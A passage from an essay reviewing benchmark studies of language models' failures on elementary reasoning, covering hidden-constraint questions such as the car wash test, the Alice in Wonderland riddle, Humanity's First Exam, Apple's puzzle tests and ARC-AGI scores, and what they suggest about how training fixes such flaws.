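To see how far the problem extends, Li and colleagues wrote a broader test of 500 prompts covering five families of hidden constraint, and gave it to 14 models, ten times each. The table gives the average accuracy on the 142 basic questions in which a constraint applies, and then the average results on CORE-100.

| Family | Example | Broad test: accuracy | CORE-100: p_A | CORE-100: p_R |
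|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire can't be driven | 93.3% | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Presence was the hardest family for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 60% of these questions right, and Llama 4 Scout got 29.4%. Across 19 scenarios written with the tempting cue at three strengths, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the cue became weaker. The broad test is less useful for judging selectivity, because its versions without the constraint differ from the originals in length and wording as well as in the crucial fact.

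CORE-100 controls for such differences and shows the same pattern. Models over-apply constraints about equally often in every family, but they seldom miss a constraint unless it involves presence. When the user wants new tires fitted across the street, the models answer "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Only 16 of the 100 pairs involve presence, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference from the other families is too large to be due to chance.

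A flaw concentrated in one family is only loosely consistent with the middle possibility, that training repairs flaws family by family. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their training covered the other four families but not presence. Li and colleagues also defined the families by the type of constraint, without reference to training.

### Impossible requests

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SaliTrap, a test made of 1,145 requests that, unlike the car wash question, have no workable answer. Each combines an impossible premise with prices, distances and times that invite calculation. One user wants 300 kilograms of sand moved by hand in a funnel whose outlet stays open, and asks how many trips it will take and what they will cost. Another plans to start studying in two days to improve the result of an exam that is already over. A model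 avoids the trap if it points out the problem straight away and doesn't carry out the task.

The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues selected the questions for being hard, so these figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. They tried candidate questions on four models, kept those that the models failed, and rewrote those where a model avoided the trap, to hide it better. All four models, including Claude Opus 4.7, were also among the 12 tested.

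The marking is also strict. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, avoided 27.1% of the traps. On another 44.0%, it noticed the problem early but still did the calculation, which counted as a failure. The user had asked for a calculation, so these failures may be due more to too much obedience than to bad reasoning.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have the necessary knowledge and fail to apply it. They took the cases in which four models had noticed a trap and complied anyway, removed the story and the numbers, and asked whether the bare claim was feasible. The models answered correctly in 90% to 97% of cases. But they had already recognised the problem in these cases, so a high score was to be expected. The experiment doesn't cover the traps that a model never noticed, which are the ones where it might lack the knowledge.

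The evidence for the car wash question is more direct. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the car wash 100 meters away, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is leading, but the model probably couldn't have used the hint without knowing that the car has to be present. Similarly, Claude could easily fix the passage about the fictional toddler in Sotala's list once someone asked.

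If a model already has the knowledge it needs, it has less to learn in training. A single habit, such as checking what the goal requires before comparing the options, might fix many flaws that look unrelated. This kind of habit made Sotala less pessimistic. Reinforcement learning might instil it by changing which existing strategies a model uses. Controlled training experiments can test this.

### Prompts that supply the habit

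Instructions in a prompt can impose such a habit temporarily, so they are an easy way to preview its effect. Jo's best single instruction told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order. This raised its score from 0 to 17 out of 20. Giving it the facts instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway at home, raised the score only to 6. In all 17 successes the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person.

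The repair often failed inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the same short prompt worked 100 times out of 100 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo then placed the instruction inside the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of directions about style, length and accuracy. The score fell to 0 out of 20 with one user's profile and 6 out of 20 with another's. Jo attributes the drop to directions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it has reasoned. In one reply, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the four steps and explained that the car had to be driven there. Jo tested one question on one family of models, with extended thinking switched off, so a model that reasons before it replies might be less vulnerable.

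Neither of Jo's experiments included a version with the constraint removed, so they can't show whether the instruction improved the model's judgement or just made it choose driving more often. Li and colleagues tested this with three similar instructions on four models. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably raised S. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to break down the goal raised its score by 0.04. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions made it slightly worse, because it started to infer constraints that weren't there.

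A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable and check whether the answer would still work. It did much more damage, lowering DeepSeek-R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 while barely changing its accuracy on the active versions. Tests that used only questions like the original would have missed this damage.

The same doubt applies to the prompts in SaliTrap. When Wu and colleagues told models to check the physical prerequisites first, DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of avoiding traps rose from 13.4% to 42.5%, and GLM-5.1's from 25.9% to 57.4%. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The gains may be real, since models plainly can recognise many of these traps, but showing this would require also testing the models on matching requests that are possible.

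These results are discouraging for the fill-in view, but not decisive. They suggest that telling a model to check the premises doesn't make it check them well. Training might still work because, unlike a prompt, it can reward good checking over millions of attempts.

### Newer and older models

Opper's test provides the best evidence that developers sometimes fix a flaw like this without trying to. Only four days passed between the original post and Wunderlich's article, too little time for any developer to train a model on the question and release it. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly ten times out of ten, while every older Claude model scored zero. Scores also rose from four to ten between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and from zero to ten between Grok-3 and Grok-4.

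A perfect score on the car wash question might only reflect a bias towards driving, but Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested on CORE-100. Li and colleagues found that it got every presence constraint right and usually answered both versions correctly in 81 of the benchmark's 100 pairs. Caution therefore explains part of its success, but not most of it. Anthropic may have trained it on other everyday problems with hidden requirements, in which case that training transferred at least to the car wash question.

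OpenAI's newer models, by contrast, scored lower than its older ones on two tests. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten in Opper's test, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored zero. On the presence questions in Li and colleagues' broad test, GPT-5.2 got 63.3% right and GPT-5.4 got 60.6%. In CORE-100, GPT-5.4 respected presence constraints only 47% of the time. OpenAI was increasing its models' abilities throughout this period, so general progress did not bring improvement on this kind of question.

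The settings may be partly responsible. Both tests used each provider's default amount of reasoning, which can differ between models, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether more thinking would help. In Opper's results, it helped two models. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored eight out of ten, while the version without reasoning scored zero. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored only two with extended thinking and zero without.

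Model size alone explains little. In the broad test, Qwen3-32B got 54.4% of the presence questions right and the smaller Qwen3-14B got 42.8%, but the newer Qwen3.5-27B got 78.3% with fewer parameters than Qwen3-32B. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and inexpensive model, was one of the five with a perfect score in Opper's test. Nobody has tested that model on the pairs, so its score could reflect an understanding of the question or just a bias towards driving.

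On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 (54.8% against 44.5%), and GPT-5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4 (45.5% against 41.2%). DeepSeek's score fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for V4 Pro, even though R1 was one of the models that Wu and colleagues used to select difficult items. V4 Pro was the most selective of the ten models in CORE-100, so it was the best at noticing hidden constraints when choosing between two options, but it was among the worst of 12 at objecting to SaliTrap's impossible requests. Either these are different abilities, or V4 Pro notices the problem and defers to the user. Wu and colleagues' figures partly support the second explanation, since V4 Pro recognised the trap and complied anyway on a third of the items.

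Later successes on the original question are much weaker evidence than those from February 2026. In *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll on Opper's website, five of six models answered "drive", including GPT-5.2, which had previously failed all ten times. Each model answered once, and the settings may have differed from those in the first test. Models trained after February may also have seen the question and its answer, which are all over the internet.

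There seem to be no published results on this question for models released since September 2026. Recent models do still fail some simple questions, such as those in Humanity's First Exam, the November test with the steaming coffee mugs. But that test uses pictures and doesn't show whether the newest models still miss presence constraints. To find out, someone would have to write new pairs about objects other than cars and give them to successive models from the same developer, with the same amount of reasoning.

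## Elementary questions repeated and slightly changed

The car wash question became so famous that a model could memorize its answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking an elementary question many times and changing details that shouldn't matter. A model that has learned the method should score about the same on every version. Repeating a question also shows whether the model's mistakes are random slips or recur each time it faces that question.

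### The Alice in Wonderland problem

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a riddle they call the Alice in Wonderland problem. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters each brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too, and the number of brothers is irrelevant. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters, but it is tempting to forget Alice and answer six. Unlike the car wash pairs, where changing one fact changed the right choice, these variations change only the numbers and can all be solved by the same method.

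Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions of the question with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each one to every model at least 30 times per prompt format. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another, with 60 tries at each. If all four versions had been equally hard for it, chance would rarely have moved a score by more than about 13 percentage points. On average, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models without reasoning training scored below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. When a model did badly on a version, its most common answer was a wrong number, so a majority vote over many attempts wouldn't have helped.

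The models could do the individual steps. Three control problems kept the riddle's first sentence but had easier questions: how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). Models that had failed the riddle did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls needs the same sum as the riddle, so the models could identify Alice as a girl and add her to her sisters. They went wrong when they had to count sisters from her brother's perspective.

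Mirzadeh and colleagues had already changed the numbers in a template in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), using a well-known set of school word problems. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that models such as GPT-4o handled those variations well, so they looked for a simpler problem that strong models still failed.

### Training on the riddle

The riddle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved all four versions nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related, then unpublished riddle that features both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original riddle had got into Claude's training data.

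To see whether training on the riddle could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on examples made from the original template. Its score rose from about zero to nearly perfect on most versions, and it also learned the version with Bob in Alice's place, but it still did poorly on the problem with both children. The training fixed the problem it covered and hardly anything beyond it. That is less transfer than we would expect even under the middle possibility, that training repairs a family of related flaws.

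The experiment shows that leaked examples could explain Claude's results, but not that they do. A month is also a short time for a published riddle to reach a finished model. Llama learned by imitating examples, some of which used the same numbers as the test. With reinforcement learning, a model finds its own method, which might transfer better.

### Reasoning models on related riddles

To test reasoning models, Nezhurina and colleagues switched to less widely known variants of the riddle. One, AIW Friends, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and the answer is still M + 1. The table compares scores on six versions of AIW Friends with scores on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics competition. A distilled model is trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought.

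| Model | 2024 AIME | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 41.7% | 15.0% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 69.0% | 7.0% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

Skill at competition mathematics predicts these scores poorly. The larger distilled Qwen model did much better than the smaller one on the AIME but almost never solved the riddle. The larger Llama model was better than the smaller one at both.

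Reasoning training did help overall. Nezhurina and colleagues averaged scores over AIW Friends and two harder problems of the same kind, one about an extended family and one about colleagues. The largest models without reasoning training, including DeepSeek-V3, scored well below 20%, while most reasoning models with around 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so R1's large lead over V3 comes from the later training. This gives some support to the fill-in view, because DeepSeek is unlikely to have aimed that training at riddles about friends and colleagues.

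It's less clear how much reinforcement learning contributed. The best model in the table, s1.1-32B, was trained without it, by imitating a small number of reasoning traces unrelated to the riddle. But those traces came from DeepSeek-R1, so s1.1-32B may have learned behavior that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning.

The average also obscures how widely DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied between versions of AIW Friends, about as much as those of the models trained only by imitation. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied much less, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule out that their training included similar riddles. These models are old, and six versions of a riddle are very few, a limitation Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. Humanity's First Exam applies the same idea to current models and many more skills.

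### How Google DeepMind built Humanity's First Exam

Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a seed question and three variations. The variations change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The questions in one family ask for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

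Kelly and colleagues collected 500 trial questions from failures that people had shared on social media after new models came out, public lists of failures, and elementary exams. They used these questions to list 23 separate skills, then wrote new seeds, each meant to test one skill. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a failure on it had to look absurd for a model that is otherwise so capable.

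In May and June 2026, the researchers also gave each candidate question to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. This left 321 seeds, and the published exam uses 136 of them, covering 20 skills. Faisal reports that for each seed in the final set, at least three of four human raters answered correctly.

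The researchers then tested 18 models, ranging from the strongest available to cheaper ones built for speed. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or the ability to run code.

### The score for a family

The main score is family pass^4. A model passes a family if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts. Suppose a model always answers three of the questions correctly and gets the fourth right 90% of the time. Its chance of passing the family is 0.9^4, or 66%, although its average accuracy on the family is 97.5%.

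The five best models got between 96% and 98% of single answers right, and each scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

On a single attempt, human raters were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models are already more accurate than people by that measure. Some of the human errors were probably careless, as in the car wash survey. We can't calculate a family score for people because the same person would have to answer the same question repeatedly.

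### Random slips or fixed gaps

These figures can be used to test where the errors come from. At one extreme, a model has the same small chance of making an error on every attempt at every question. If it is right 97% of the time, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97^4) and 16 in a row only 61% of the time (0.97^16). At the other extreme, a model gets certain questions wrong every time and all the others right every time. With an accuracy of 97%, it always fails about 16 of the 544 questions. If those 16 are in different families, it fails 12% of the families and scores 88%.

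| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Average of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on single answers | 97.8% | about 97% |
| Family pass^4 if errors were random slips | 70% | 61% |
| Family pass^4 with fixed gaps, one per affected family | 91% | 88% |
| Measured family pass^4 | 92.4% | 85.8% |

The measured scores are close to the fixed-gap figures and far from the random-slip figures. Even Gemini 4 Carbon's 80.5% is well above the 72% that a model with 98% accuracy would score if its errors were random slips.

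About 72 of Astra's 3,264 answers were wrong. If these errors had been spread at random, Astra would have lost about 41 of the 136 families. It actually lost the equivalent of about ten, or one for every seven wrong answers.

So the errors cluster on particular questions or families, but the models may still solve these sometimes. A few families in which a model is right half the time could produce a similar score. The perfect family pass@4 result shows that no family was completely beyond the top five models. But if one correct answer to any of the four questions is enough for that score, a model could still fail one of them every time. Counts for each question, unlike family scores, could distinguish a question that a model never solves from several that it solves unreliably.

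A model trained with GRPO, the algorithm described earlier, learns little from rare slips but would get a strong signal from a question it gets right half the time. Developers could therefore probably fix many of these failures quickly by adding similar questions to the training set. The exam can't show whether more training on other tasks would fix them too.

Faulty questions would also produce clustered errors. If Astra always gave the reasonable answer, about 12 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key would be enough to account for all of its errors. The human check makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a seed could stay in the exam when one rater in four disagreed with the key.

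### Errors in reading pictures

Misread pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% to miscounting objects. Pictures account for so many errors partly because 316 of the 544 questions include one, but a wrong answer was still at least about twice as likely on a question with a picture as on one without.

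Kelly and colleagues found that letting a model reason for longer helps far less with perception than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that a model that misreads a picture goes on to reason from the wrong facts. Running code might let the model enlarge part of the picture and look again, but the exam doesn't allow that.

This is a problem for the fill-in view, at least for pictures, because a better chain of thought can't do much about a mug that the model didn't see. But the evidence is indirect, because giving a finished model more time to think isn't the same as training it more. Reinforcement learning on pictures might improve how the model reads them. That would fit the middle possibility, in which visual failures become less common together once developers add visual tasks.

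Some people would also hesitate to call miscounting mugs in a picture a reasoning flaw, although it fits the definition used here. The 228 questions without pictures better test whether reasoning itself has become reliable, and extra thinking helps more on them.

### Stronger and weaker models

Kelly and colleagues pick 12 of the models to compare, four each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All 12 scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, but their scores on family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Weak and strong models therefore differ much more in whether they succeed every time than in whether they can ever solve something in a family.

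The best models' higher scores can't come from training on these exact questions, because the researchers wrote the seed questions themselves and have kept 432 of the 544 questions private. Either the stronger models improved in general or their developers trained them on similar tasks, and both explanations involve some transfer. These scores are therefore better evidence against the strict view that each flaw must be patched separately than a success on the car wash question would be.

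Reliability doesn't follow general ability exactly, though. Google's Gemini 4 Neon finished third, ahead of the company's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 trailed both. The earlier Claude Fable 5 failed nearly all the simple visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, so poor vision may explain part of Fable 5.2's lower score. Scores also change with the amount of computing effort a model is set to spend on each answer, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

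The way the researchers chose the seeds makes it harder to compare older models with newer ones. The exam includes only seeds that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which came out later, do well on most of them, but this may overstate progress because some of the older models' errors could have been random slips. If each older model had a 3% chance of a slip on some question, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers would be 46%. The question could then easily enter the exam although none of the models found it hard, and the older models would also do better on it in a second test. To measure progress fairly, someone would have to write new questions without consulting any model and give them to both generations.

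Because the researchers discarded questions that all five models answered correctly every time, the exam doesn't measure how often models fail elementary questions in ordinary use. The failure rate on a random sample of easy questions would be lower.

These 18 models also differ in size, pretraining and how they process pictures, so no comparison between them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The riddle results for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 come closer to a controlled comparison because the two models share a base model.

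Future results on the exam could reveal more about how developers fix such failures. Google DeepMind has published 112 of the questions. If later models improve much more on those than on the private ones, their developers have probably trained on the published questions or close copies. Similar gains on both sets would suggest broader improvement, though new training tasks covering the same 20 skills could also produce them.

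Google DeepMind is also running a public competition until 15 December, with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. One competition can't show whether simple failures are becoming harder to find, as the fill-in view predicts, but repeating it with later models could, especially if the organisers recorded how many questions people tried before finding one the models got wrong.

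## Puzzle tests built to defeat memorised solutions

Humanity's First Exam is too new to show how fast models overcome a weakness, but two other sets of puzzles have a longer record. Their designers wanted problems that a model couldn't solve by recalling an answer, and some readers took models' early failures as evidence of a lasting limit. Researchers at Apple published the first set in June 2025. The second is the ARC-AGI series of visual puzzles and games. Scores rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months on its second version, and from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months on its third.

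### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules, and checked every move with a simulator. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be left with a rival's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

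To free the largest disk in the Tower of Hanoi, the solver first moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg. The largest disk then takes one move, and the smaller ones have to move again to go on top of it. If T(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, with T(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work, but the method stays the same.

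Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and on DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. None of the models could run code. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds, though the reasoning models could solve somewhat larger puzzles before this happened. In the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

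Two other findings made this look like a limit on reasoning itself. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model collapsed, its chain of thought became shorter, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same puzzle size.

As with the riddles, R1 outperformed V3 because of its later training, which extended the range of puzzles it could solve but didn't give it a procedure that worked at every size. Claude solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi nearly every time, but in a river crossing that takes 11 moves it usually went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few larger river crossings because these are rare on the web. This would favour the patch view, but each move in a river crossing is also harder, because the solver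 must check who is with whom on both banks and in the boat.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and small slips

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, objected that the models had run into limits on answer length, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

The second objection was correct for the larger river crossings. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, so no answer could have counted as right. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a later version, along with towers of more than 12 disks. The main result still holds, because the models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved.

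The models made their first mistakes much too early for solution length to be the main cause of their failures. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. The objection about length does have some merit for the tallest towers. At roughly ten tokens a move, a ten-disk solution takes about 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens allowed, and the prompt required models to list every move of each candidate solution in their chain of thought.

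Small errors might also add up, though this doesn't fully fit the results either. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will finish five disks 73% of the time (0.99^31), eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. A low, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse, and cutting it to one in 1,000 would raise the ten-disk score to 36%. But a first mistake around move 40 implies an error rate of about 2.5% per move, at which Claude would have finished only 46% of the five-disk puzzles. It finished nearly all of them, so its error rate must have risen with the size of the puzzle. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12.

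A short program solves any Tower of Hanoi, just as a search program solved Sotala's sliding puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues excluded programs to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. They tested only models from early 2025 or earlier. Models from 2026 can plan and carry out long sequences of moves in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, which is indirect evidence of how they would do on these puzzles. But those games return an updated board after every action, so the player doesn't have to track it through hundreds of written moves.

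### What an ARC-AGI task involves

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) in 2019 and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series. In an ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. One rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule often has several steps or uses shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver can learn only from the examples. People take about five minutes per task on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

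*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's benchmark of the same name, a set of 135 games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and close resemblance to existing video games.

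The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. Later levels also count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of five levels, at human efficiency, gets a fifteenth of the marks for that game. The best launch score, 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, is what a model would get by doing this in about four of the 55 test games and failing completely in the rest. The strict scoring therefore wasn't hiding much success.

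The human score of 100% can also be misleading. The foundation kept a game if at least two of ten testers finished it, and it took the baseline from people who completed each level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### ARC-AGI-2 and practice on similar puzzles

Language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. In the announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet mentioned that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Five months later, o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format. The tested versions and computing budgets differed, but o3's skill at the first set clearly hadn't carried over to longer combinations of rules. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the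 Effective Altruism Forum, cited the result as evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |

The figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from a comparison by IntuitionLabs, and the later ones come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The patch view predicts abrupt changes like the 35-point jump between two consecutive OpenAI models, though a higher reasoning setting could explain some of that jump.

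In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation writes that it believes developers' models had practised on similar puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". Developers can have a model invent and solve tasks in the ARC-AGI format, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks, so a private test puzzle would usually be close to something in the training set. The foundation's evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's chain of thought. The test presented the grids as digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those digits have in ARC-AGI.

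This shows that Google's training data included ARC-AGI material, which isn't surprising because the public tasks are freely available online. It doesn't show that Google generated practice tasks, or how many points such practice would have added. Even a model trained on a million practice puzzles has to work out the particular rule in each private task, so some transfer took place, though possibly only to closely related puzzles.

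Software around the model also helped. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq reached 54% with a program that made Gemini 3 Pro refine its answers, while the best commercial model on its own had a verified score of 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. In the foundation's annual competition, where entries run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, one entrant describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard (Frieder, 2026). Several copies of an open-weight model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another copy revises their answers. Frieder credits many choices in design and training, none of them decisive on its own.

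### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's memory

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The models usually noticed what an action did but couldn't work out how it fitted into the game as a whole. In one game, Claude had learned by its sixth action how to turn a container and how to dip it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target image. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, which fits the template idea that Sotala took from Ruthenis. Winning one level didn't always help with the next. Claude finished the first level of another game with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second because it kept to that theory.

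Some of the trouble came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explained that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched from deleting old moves to summarising them, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

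The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general settings like these, which any customer can use, but not software made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
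|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two November scores on the standard setup come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter posts *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the second of which quotes ARC Prize. Memory settings account for 37 points of GPT-6 Astra's best score. But scores on the standard setup also rose 55 points in about two months, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Memory settings can't account for that rise, so the models themselves got much better at these games.

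Longer reasoning helped Astra much less on the adapted setup than on the standard one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort. On the adapted setup, Astra scored 96.7% with effort set to "none" and at most 99.9% at any level. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. Extra reasoning seems to have partly made up for lost memory, and was hardly necessary when the memory was intact.

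Results from a more elaborate harness, Schema, suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol had much of the necessary ability in July. Schema makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan moves. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, with no change to its weights. The score somewhat overstates the model's ability, because games that scored below 80 got a second run at a higher setting, with the better result kept, and the public games are easier than the private ones. A harness that works on familiar games can also fail on new ones. ARC Prize tested one from Duke University that was built using only three games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

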